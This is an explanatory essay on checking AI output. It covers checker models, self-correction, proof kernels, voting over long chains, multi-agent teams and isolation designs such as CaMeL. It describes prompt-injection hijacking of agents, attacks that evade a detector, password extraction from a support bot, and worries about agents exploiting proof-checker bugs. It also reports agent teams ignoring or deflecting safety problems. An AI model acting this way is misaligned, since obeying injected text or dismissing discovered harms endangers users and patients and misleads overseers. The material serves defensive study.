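A panel is most useful to a company that can't tell which of its models is best. The best judge on one task may be ordinary on another. In Kohli's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, with 84.2 percent, but it scored only 68.3 percent on MNLI, where the panel's vote scored 72.0 percent. To find the best judge for a new task, a company needs correct answers to a sample of that task's items. With that sample, it can also compare the panel with each member directly, and it has no reason to use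 the panel if a single model does as well.

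## Experiments with checker models

A checker's value depends on how many of its generator's wrong answers it accepts, which can only be measured by experiment. Researchers usually have models solve problems with known answers, then use another model or a set of tests to judge each solution.

### Checks within and across model families

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 openly available models solve nine kinds of problem, from Sudoku and school mathematics to graduate-level science. The models then judged whether answers were correct, including their own answers, those of other models in the same family (such as a larger and a smaller Llama 3), and those of models from other families.

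Lu and colleagues scored each pairing by its gain, which is the generator's accuracy on the answers the checker accepts minus its accuracy on all its answers. If a generator is right 60 percent of the time, and 75 percent of the answers that pass the checker are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. A checker's accuracy can be misleading. With a generator that is right 90 percent of the time, a checker that approves everything is 90 percent accurate but has a gain of zero. To test the measure, they resampled answers with 144 pairs of smaller models. The predicted gains tracked the actual ones, more closely with ten attempts per problem than with three.

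Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checks by models in the same family, and most from checks by models in other families. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own answers. They were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

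One likely reason that a model's check of its own answers adds little is that judges favor models similar to themselves, as Goel and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues likewise found that checkers accepted wrong answers more often when their own written solutions were more similar to the solver's, even when the two models came from different families. Another reason is that newer models already check their work as they solve a problem, so a separate check by the same model mostly repeats that work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of answers from Qwen3 models and 73 percent of those from DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

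The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of using a checker from another family, because it doesn't hold the generator's strength fixed. When a strong model checks other families, many of the generators are weaker than it is and leave more errors to find than its own output would.

Training a checker on graded solutions may also make its model family less important. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) trained checkers from three models on the same 10,778 graded solutions, which came from all three models. Checkers built from the same model as the generator did about 1 point better than the others on 81 test problems, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Choosing a checker from a different family than the generator's is still a sensible precaution for a company that uses an off-the-shelf checker.

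Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions that depend on factual knowledge. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but checking a fact usually requires knowing it. The coding agent's checker may therefore be better at confirming that a patch handles a given refund correctly than at identifying the company's rounding rule.

### Errors a model misses in its own work

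A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because it doesn't look for errors in what it has just written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguished between these explanations by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model could then continue. The roughly 2,000 errors ranged from the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 to mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

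Fourteen models without special training in reasoning were on average 64.5 percent less likely to reach the right answer when an error was in their own reply than when the same error came from a user. Tsui calls this gap a blind spot. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60 percent of the time after a user's error might do so 21 percent of the time after its own.

The 64.5 percent figure also does not measure how often models miss their mistakes in ordinary use, because Tsui planted the errors. In a separate test, Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. A fresh copy of a model can therefore catch some errors that the original left uncorrected, but it misses most of the natural ones. This fits the small gains from self-checking in Lu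 and colleagues' study, where the checker also received the answer as something to judge rather than as its own unfinished reply.

Tsui traces the gap to training data. Ordinary training conversations contain almost no examples of someone making a mistake and then fixing it, whereas text from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contains many. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the gap by 89 percent. With the word added, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer after 90 percent of its planted errors, up from 57 percent without it and about the same as DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. Reasoning models generally had little or no gap. For these models, the more important errors are those the model still accepts when it rechecks its work, which a self-check is poorly suited to finding.

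### Stronger generators make less visible errors

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to more than 4,000 problems. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those from a strong one, Qwen3-32B. The checker and the strong generator come from the same company, so their similarity may explain part of the difference. But nearly all the checkers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger generators, in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. A smaller comparison of mathematics generators by Rajput and colleagues also suggested this pattern.

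Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. Strong generators more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result reads like a correct solution.

The table shows how this affects a company that upgrades its generator. The figures are based on the measured rejection rates and three assumptions: the weak generator is right 40 percent of the time, the strong one is right 80 percent of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer.

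| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers per 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong answers per 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Share of wrong answers the checker accepts | 32% | 83% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 19 | 17 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 68% | 83% |
| Gain from checking | 28 points | 3 points |

The upgrade is still worthwhile, but the checker now contributes very little. The generator makes only a third as many errors, yet the number of wrong answers that get through barely falls. A company that assumed the checker would keep catching 68 percent of errors would expect about 6 wrong answers to get through, but the actual number is 17.

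Zhou and colleagues found that neither GPT-4o nor a much smaller checker, Qwen2.5-7B, improved a strong generator's accuracy by more than about 10 points. Checkers also rejected more correct answers on hard problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so a checker that made a mistake in its own solution would reject a correct one. On hard problems, 39 percent of the false rejections contained such a mistake.

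Checking can also make a smaller generator competitive with a larger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) was 10.3 points less accurate than the 27-billion version. When GPT-4o checked both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. Across whole problem sets, checking typically closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model.

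### Unit tests as checkers

Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Stroebl and colleagues used them to measure the ceiling on resampling that their theory predicts. Their checker was the original unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They counted code as correct only if it also passed the extended versions of both sets, which have many more tests for the same tasks. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

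Code from weaker models was more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the extended ones. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution converted decimals to whole numbers first, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For some of the weaker models, solutions that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so these models could not match GPT-4o however many times they tried.

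This result is compatible with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that weak generators' errors are easier to catch, because the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the table above, the checker catches a far larger share of the weak generator's errors. But the weak generator makes so many more errors that 32 percent of its accepted answers are wrong, compared with 17 percent for the strong generator.

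Stopping early also improved results in these tests, as it did in the theoretical model. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for each correct solution and subtracted a penalty for each accepted wrong one. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested. With a high enough penalty, it was better not to use the model at all. As the number of attempts increased, the risk of a false accept rose quickly for some models and slowly for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

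Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so writing better tests for those tasks may help more than changing the number of attempts. The accepted wrong solutions also tended to be less readable and to follow naming rules less often. Reviewers could use both properties to decide what to read first, though neither proves that code is wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues presented the work at ICLR in 2026, but the models date from 2024 or earlier. The ceiling does not depend on the models' age, but the measured rates and the best number of attempts may be quite different for a current agent working in a large repository. The tests came from people and, by the study's definition, rejected no correct code. But agents often write their own tests, and an agent that misunderstands a task may build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests.

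### When more attempts do not produce better answers

Yue and Qu's geometry study, which used newer models, found a related limit with a learned checker. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, made 16 attempts at each of 441 hard problems. The checker scored every attempt, and the system chose an answer by a vote in which higher-scoring attempts counted for more.

| Attempts per problem | At least one attempt is right | Simple vote is right | Checker-weighted vote is right |
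|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 49.5% | 30.8% | 36.8% |
| 8 | 60.3% | 33.1% | 37.9% |
| 16 | 68.9% | 33.6% | 38.0% |

Going from 8 to 16 attempts produced a right answer for many more problems, but the system rarely chose it. When only one of the 16 attempts was right, the weighted vote found it 5 percent of the time, and choosing the single highest-scoring attempt found it 15 percent of the time. When three or more attempts were right, the weighted vote did better. The checker clearly improved on a simple vote, but the main obstacle had moved from producing a right answer to recognizing it.

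### Checks that make the system worse

A checker can do more damage when it controls what the generator writes next. In a guided search, the generator writes several versions of the first step of a solution, a checker scores them, and the generator continues only from the highest-scoring ones. This repeats until the solutions are complete. If the checker discards every promising version at any step, the search cannot recover. If the chance of this is 3 percent at each step, independently, a ten-step search has about a 26 percent chance of failing this way.

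*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with writing many complete solutions without guidance. A problem counted as solved if any finished solution was right. On school mathematics, search guided by a step-by-step checker was more than 20 points ahead when each method produced one solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and about 5 points behind at 32. On harder competition problems, it ended almost 30 points behind.

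In at least 77 percent of the failed searches that Yu and colleagues analyzed, the checker discarded a promising partial solution at some step. Guided search's disadvantage was larger on difficult problems and on problems unlike those in the checker's training data, where a company would most want the help. Guided search also used more computation per finished solution because it generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept.

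These results come from two models with 7 billion parameters. A user wouldn't necessarily get more right answers from plain sampling, because someone still has to find the right solution among the 32, which the geometry study shows can be difficult. But the results do show that an early check can remove right answers that a later, better check would have accepted. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes how small checker errors can build up in this way and proposes a search that sometimes returns to an earlier step. This search outperformed the methods it was compared with on both artificial and real language tasks.

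A repair step can lower accuracy by changing answers that were already right. Yue and Qu trained a small model to correct wrong solutions and leave right ones alone, using 935 examples of both. When they added it to a system that made four attempts per problem, accuracy fell from 82.6 to 71.2 percent. The model corrected 5 wrong answers but made 26 right answers wrong. With 16 attempts, accuracy fell by 16.3 points.

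The published figures imply that the four-attempt test had 184 problems, with 152 right answers and 32 wrong ones before the repair. The model therefore broke about 17 percent of the right answers and fixed about 16 percent of the wrong ones. Because there were almost five times as many right answers as wrong ones, a repair step at this starting accuracy has to fix wrong answers at nearly five times the rate at which it breaks right ones to avoid lowering accuracy. A repair step that helps a weak generator can therefore become harmful when the generator improves, even if the repair model has not changed.

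According to Yue and Qu, the model had learned to solve problems again rather than to edit solutions carefully. The experiment was exploratory and tested one small model, so it is not evidence that repair generally fails. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, had a milder form of the same problem. When Yue and Qu asked it to judge proposed answers without seeing the reasoning behind them, about 22 percent of its confident rejections were of right answers. A system that sent every rejected answer for repair would put those right answers at risk.

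### Proof kernels

The geometry study also found that many right answers rested on faulty reasoning. GPT-5.4 examined 195 solutions with the right final answer and judged that the given facts supported the reasoning in only 12. A person who reviewed 20 of these verdicts agreed with all of them. About 12 percent of the rejections involved details that the written problem did not fully settle, such as the order of points in a diagram, so some may have been too strict. A checker that looks only at final answers would still accept much invalid reasoning.

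A proof kernel is a small program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Like the verified routine in Sha's sorting example, it is ordinary software rather than a learned model. If it has no bugs, it never accepts an invalid proof, so repeated attempts and more convincing mistakes don't make an accepted proof less trustworthy.

The largest test of this arrangement came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and at 17 million lines is far too long for people to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it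 as correct.

Besides the kernel's check, the certification had to establish that the file proved the actual Riemann hypothesis, since a file of this size could contain an easier statement under the same name and a proof of that instead. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people also compiled the proof and obtained the same exported file for checking.

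A proof could also pass Lean's check without establishing the theorem if it assumed its conclusion as an axiom or used an altered copy of Mathlib. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled out both. The main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and the Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a coding agent built on models from the same company as those used for the proof. Ordinary programs produced the results, and other people can run them, so the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, which would be a serious weakness given the shared origin.

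The kernel can still have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in 2026 of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted. The community responded by running several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. Separately written programs can share faults, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, so Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and it also accepted the Riemann proof.

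A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part one half, so the formal statement has to exclude the negative even numbers. If it didn't exclude them, it would be false, and the mistake would be discovered because nobody could prove the statement. If it excluded too many numbers, it might be provable but weaker than the hypothesis, and only someone who read it carefully would notice.

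In this case there is good reason to trust the statement. It is short, experts in Lean and number theory had examined it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Alpöge's release also proves results about Dirichlet L-functions, a wider class of functions, and its statements of those results were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines these statements clause by clause and shows that two of them depend on a strict inequality. Writing "at least zero" instead of "greater than zero" would have included actual zeros that the hypothesis does not cover.

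The proof kernel reduces what people have to check from 17 million lines to about twenty. A formal rounding rule for the billing program would also be short, but unlike the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, it would probably not have been studied for years by outside experts.

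## Experiments with chains and teams of models

Few tasks produce output that a proof kernel can check. Most of a coding agent's work is a long series of steps, which developers often split among several agents. The agents may work one after another in a chain, or as a team in which each takes one part of the task.

### How errors compound along a chain

If each step is independently right with probability q and nothing corrects mistakes, a chain of s steps succeeds with probability qˢ. At 99 percent per step, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 90 percent of the time, a chain of a hundred about 37 percent of the time, and a chain of a thousand about once in 23,000 attempts.

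Correcting errors at every step makes a long chain much more reliable. If three models vote on each step, and each errs independently 1 percent of the time, the vote is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time and a hundred steps succeed 97 percent of the time. If three agents instead each complete the whole chain and vote only at the end, at least two of them reach the right result only 30 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a single agent.

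Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, distinguishes between errors the agent later recovers from and errors it never corrects. Recovery makes long tasks succeed more often than the formula predicts. But one error can also lead to others, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. It estimates, from a manual reading of failed runs, that something similar happened in about 20 percent of failures on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, 33 percent on one of online shopping and 48 percent on one of simulated household tasks. These figures are rough because whether a step was a mistake is often a matter of opinion. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law. The evidence it reviews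 suggests that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for correcting errors at every step. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks.

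Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contained the positions of the disks, the previous move and a fixed procedure. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk where it was. The model returned its move and the new positions, which went into the next prompt. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, because they estimated it would finish the task more cheaply than the other commercial models they tested.

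For each move, the software collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose the right answer has probability p and a single wrong answer has the rest. A required lead of k votes then selects the right answer with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If a single answer is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35 percent chance of getting every move right, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9 percent chance. If a single answer is wrong 10 percent of the time, a lead of eight still gives a 98 percent chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

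This calculation depends on small steps. If each agent made 10,000 moves before a vote, two agents would rarely produce the same sequence, and by the paper's formula the cost would be more than ten thousand times as high at an error rate of 0.1 percent.

The software also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or in the wrong format. Long answers usually meant that the model had become confused. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.1 percent for shorter ones. Discarding suspect answers helped mainly by reducing repeated errors on the same move. If errors had been independent, the first two answers would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole run. The actual number was much higher when the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones,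 and it fell when they discarded both kinds.

The system made every move correctly. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers for that move, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2. Two groups of wrong answers proposed the same illegal move but gave different resulting positions. The software counted them as different answers, which made it easier for the right answer to get ahead.

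### What other tasks would need

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a known plan, and it suits voting unusually well. Every move has exactly one right answer, so software can compare answers character by character. The prompt contains everything the model needs, and the moves are about equally hard however many disks there are. The researchers could also measure the error rate beforehand because they knew the right answers.

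Most of a coding agent's work lacks these properties. Two correct patches may be worded differently, and no fixed procedure determines which file to change. Some steps, such as deleting a folder, take effect immediately, so the vote has to happen before the step is run.

Even when software can compare the answers, voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one at every step. Suppose the model prefers a wrong answer on 1 step in 100,000. A million-step task would contain about ten such steps, and voting would almost certainly fail on at least one. A pilot test of 10,000 random steps would have a 90 percent chance of missing all of them. Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on 10,000 random moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. This result was encouraging but could not rule out rare hard moves like move number 10,241.

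*LEAD* (2026) found this limit on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where the player moves pieces past one another along a line. At each step, the system took a vote among 32 answers from o4-mini. The main source of error was working out the position after a move, rather than choosing the move, and the full system did little better than the model on that operation alone. A few lines of ordinary code could work out the position instead.

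Someone also has to divide the task into steps. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had models split multiplication problems themselves and vote on each split. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers correctly every time and pairs of six-digit numbers about 95 percent of the time. This is promising, but arithmetic has well-known ways to split a problem and one right answer to each part, so the method may work less well on other tasks.

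### Estimating very low failure rates

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a chain in which several copies of a checker vote on each answer, and the generator tries again if too few approve. Watts and Sokol estimate that each fixed increase in cost cuts the failure rate tenfold, and that the rate could reach one in a trillion at 109 to 160 times the cost of a single unchecked answer.

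Watts and Sokol tested the method on two prompts. In one, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave in or made another mistake 62 percent of the time. In the other, a customer tried to get a password from a support assistant built on GPT-3.5, an older model, and succeeded 22 percent of the time. They then required four of six checkers to approve each answer, and collected 1,000 accepted answers for each prompt. The failure rate fell to 15.6 percent on the mathematics problem and 3.2 percent on the password prompt. On the mathematics problem, each accepted answer cost about 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

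These are real improvements, and the estimates predicted them fairly well. But the proof behind the figure of one in a trillion assumes that the answer checkers approve most often is safe, which the experiment could not test at that scale. If that answer is unsafe, stricter checking eventually leaves mostly unsafe answers, as a long enough chain did in Han's example. Watts and Sokol say that nobody can fully guarantee the assumption when there are so many possible answers.

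In the password example, even a rare blind spot would make the estimate wrong. If 1 percent of the answers that reveal the password do so in a way that the checkers never notice, the blind-spot ceiling keeps the failure rate from falling below about 0.3 percent, however many checkers vote. Watts and Sokol based their estimate on 50 answers, only 11 of which revealed the password. A sample of 11 would include no such unnoticed answer about 90 percent of the time. The estimate also covers only one attack, and a real attacker would try others.

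The low error rate in the million-step result is much better supported. More than a million consecutive correct moves are good evidence that the error rate after voting is below about 3 in a million, at least for moves of that kind. By the same reasoning, even 1,000 accepted answers with no failures would only show that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent.

### Teams and single agents with similar budgets

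In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, three agents work separately and the system joins their outputs. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigns work to three agents and checks what they return. In a decentralized team, three agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets the agents message one another.

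All the systems had the same tools and prompts, and the researchers matched the total number of iterations and the average amount of reasoning. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a follow-up, enforces a spending limit on every task. It points out that the original study describes no such limit, so the budgets in that study were equal only on average.

The table shows average success rates for three of the designs. Some figures for independent teams are approximate because they come from rounded percentage changes.

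| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 21% | 31.9% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Teams did best on financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations separately before the coordinator combined their findings. On the planning tasks, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. One agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. The centralized team used up its budget on messages by assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

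The Towers of Hanoi is also strictly sequential, so a fixed order of steps does not by itself rule out using many agents. Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent the complete position, allowed no discussion between agents and collected at least three answers per move. The planning teams instead had to share a limited budget and rely on one another's messages. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) suggests that such messages can lose information. It found that, with equal reasoning budgets, one agent matched or beat teams on questions requiring several linked inferences.

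Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work caused by poor coordination, based on the text the agents produced, and do not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. On a simple average of the six benchmarks, a single agent failed about 55 percent of tasks, a centralized team 56 percent and an independent team 62 percent. In the study's statistical model, the amplification figure had no clear effect of its own on success.

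The coordinator did catch some errors. Independent teams overlooked previously established information at a rate of 24.1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for centralized teams. But coordination also introduced errors that a single agent cannot make, such as misreading another agent's message. These errors occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent in centralized teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid ones. The poor results of independent teams are not evidence against voting, because those teams never compared their answers or took a vote.

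The study suggests using one agent when it already succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This fits the results for planning and software, but the statistical support is weaker than the paper implies. The tendency for extra agents to help less on easier tasks is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the small number of benchmarks, which is six. Two of the benchmarks also used only 20 tasks each. A company should treat 45 percent as a rough guide and test both a single agent and a team on its own work.

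### Safety problems that no agent takes on

Dividing a task among agents can also create a failure that the same model would avoid working alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that across 12 tasks, teams met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical requirements less well. Agents focused on their own part of the task and overlooked requirements that applied to the whole.

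Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that a missed case would be fatal, and that the program should catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so catching that many cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

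The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. A manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models they tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict a small gap on another.

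Part of the explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less to prevent a harm because someone else could act. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and found that agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer problems. When they did discover one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or say that another agent should fix it. In the billing example, one agent might write the rounding function, another the refund code and a third the invoice layout, but none of them would run last month's invoices through the whole program.

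On the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84 percent of the average gap between teams and single agents. The researchers did not assign these behaviors at random, so this does not prove that the behaviors caused the gap. On the news task, the same differences accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant.

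Having agents check one another did not reliably close the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The researchers tried assigning each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another and having the manager review everything. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably work either.

Two other changes were more promising. One made a single coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. The other had the manager write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team across the five models.

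| Change | More sepsis cases caught | Less misinformation recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Safety specification | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

Only the combination of the safety lead and the specification worked fairly consistently, and even then teams did worse than single agents on average on the news task. The two changes seem to work differently. On the sepsis task, the safety lead made the team test its program and fix the problems it found. The specification did not increase testing, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

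A program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis but far exceeds the budget, so a higher safety score does not necessarily mean a better program. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard because it shows what the model does when it can see the whole task. Every agent in the team was the same model, so by that standard, the division of labor caused the extra missed cases.

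## Isolation designs: what is proved and what benchmarks show

Isolation designs can protect a system from prompt injection by splitting work between models. One model reads untrusted text but has no tools, while a second plans the work and directs the tools without ever reading that text. Ordinary software keeps the two apart, so the protection doesn't depend on either model recognizing an attack. These designs do little about a model's ordinary mistakes, and they make some mistakes harder to catch because the planning model cannot see the results.

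### Why outside text can take over an agent

A language model receives its input as a single stream of text. For an agent, the stream contains the user's request followed by whatever its tools return, such as emails, web pages or files. To use a tool, the model writes a command in an agreed format. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input. Nothing in the stream reliably separates the user's instructions from sentences that a stranger wrote. If an email tells the agent to forward the user's messages, the model may write the forwarding command, and the software will run it like any other command.

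*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) compares the hijacked agent to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who has less. Hijacking requires both untrusted text and tools. A model without tools can at worst write a misleading answer after reading a hostile email, and a stranger has no way to reach a model that has tools but reads only the user's requests. Prompt injection is therefore partly a problem of how developers connect the parts of a system.

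Many defenses instead try to recognize malicious text, but an attacker can search for text they miss. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses, including PIGuard, a checker model trained to detect injected instructions. PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed set against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. But when another model kept revising the attack text, using only information about which attempts worked, 28 percent of attacks succeeded.

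### The two-model pattern

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send Bob the file he asked for. The file name and his address are in the meeting notes." Other people can edit the notes, and one of them has added malicious instructions. An ordinary agent that reads the notes may follow those instructions and send a different file, delete the user's email or do anything else its tools allow.

Willison's pattern divides the job between two models and a controller, which is ordinary software:

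1. The privileged model receives only the user's request and asks for the meeting notes. The controller fetches them and stores them under a name such as $NOTES, without showing the contents to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the file name and address in $NOTES. The controller gives the notes to the quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The controller stores the answers as $FILE and $ADDRESS, and tells the privileged model only that they are ready.
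4. The privileged model asks to send $FILE to $ADDRESS. The controller fills in the real values and sends the file.

The instructions in the notes can no longer cause a deletion, because the model that could trigger one never sees them. But they can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The controller then follows the privileged model's unchanged plan and sends the file to that address.

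The privileged model may receive an answer from the quarantined model only if ordinary software can confirm that the answer is harmless. For example, if the quarantined model sorts an email into one of five categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of the five permitted words. Malicious text in the email could still make the quarantined model choose the wrong category, but it could not pass a new instruction to the privileged model.

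Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the design.

### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues identified the problem with the address in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and presented CaMeL, a system to deal with it. Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request in a restricted version of Python. In the example, the program reads the notes, has the quarantined model extract the file name and address, fetches the file and sends it.

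An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where every value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities. The address comes from the notes, so the interpreter marks it and anything computed from it as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a policy. A policy for sending files might require that the user already trusts the recipient. If the address fails this check, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

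| Design | What malicious text in the notes cannot do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Nothing is ruled out | Trigger any action the agent's tools allow |
| Two-model pattern | Add an action, such as deleting email | Change which file goes out and who receives it |
| CaMeL without policies | Add an action to the program | Change which file goes out and who receives it |
| CaMeL with the recipient policy | Add an action, or send the file to an untrusted address without approval | Send the wrong file to a trusted person, or get the user to approve a wrong address |

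The design can also help with privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing the program, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer may be enough. The company that runs the privileged model would then never receive the notes.

### What the guarantee covers

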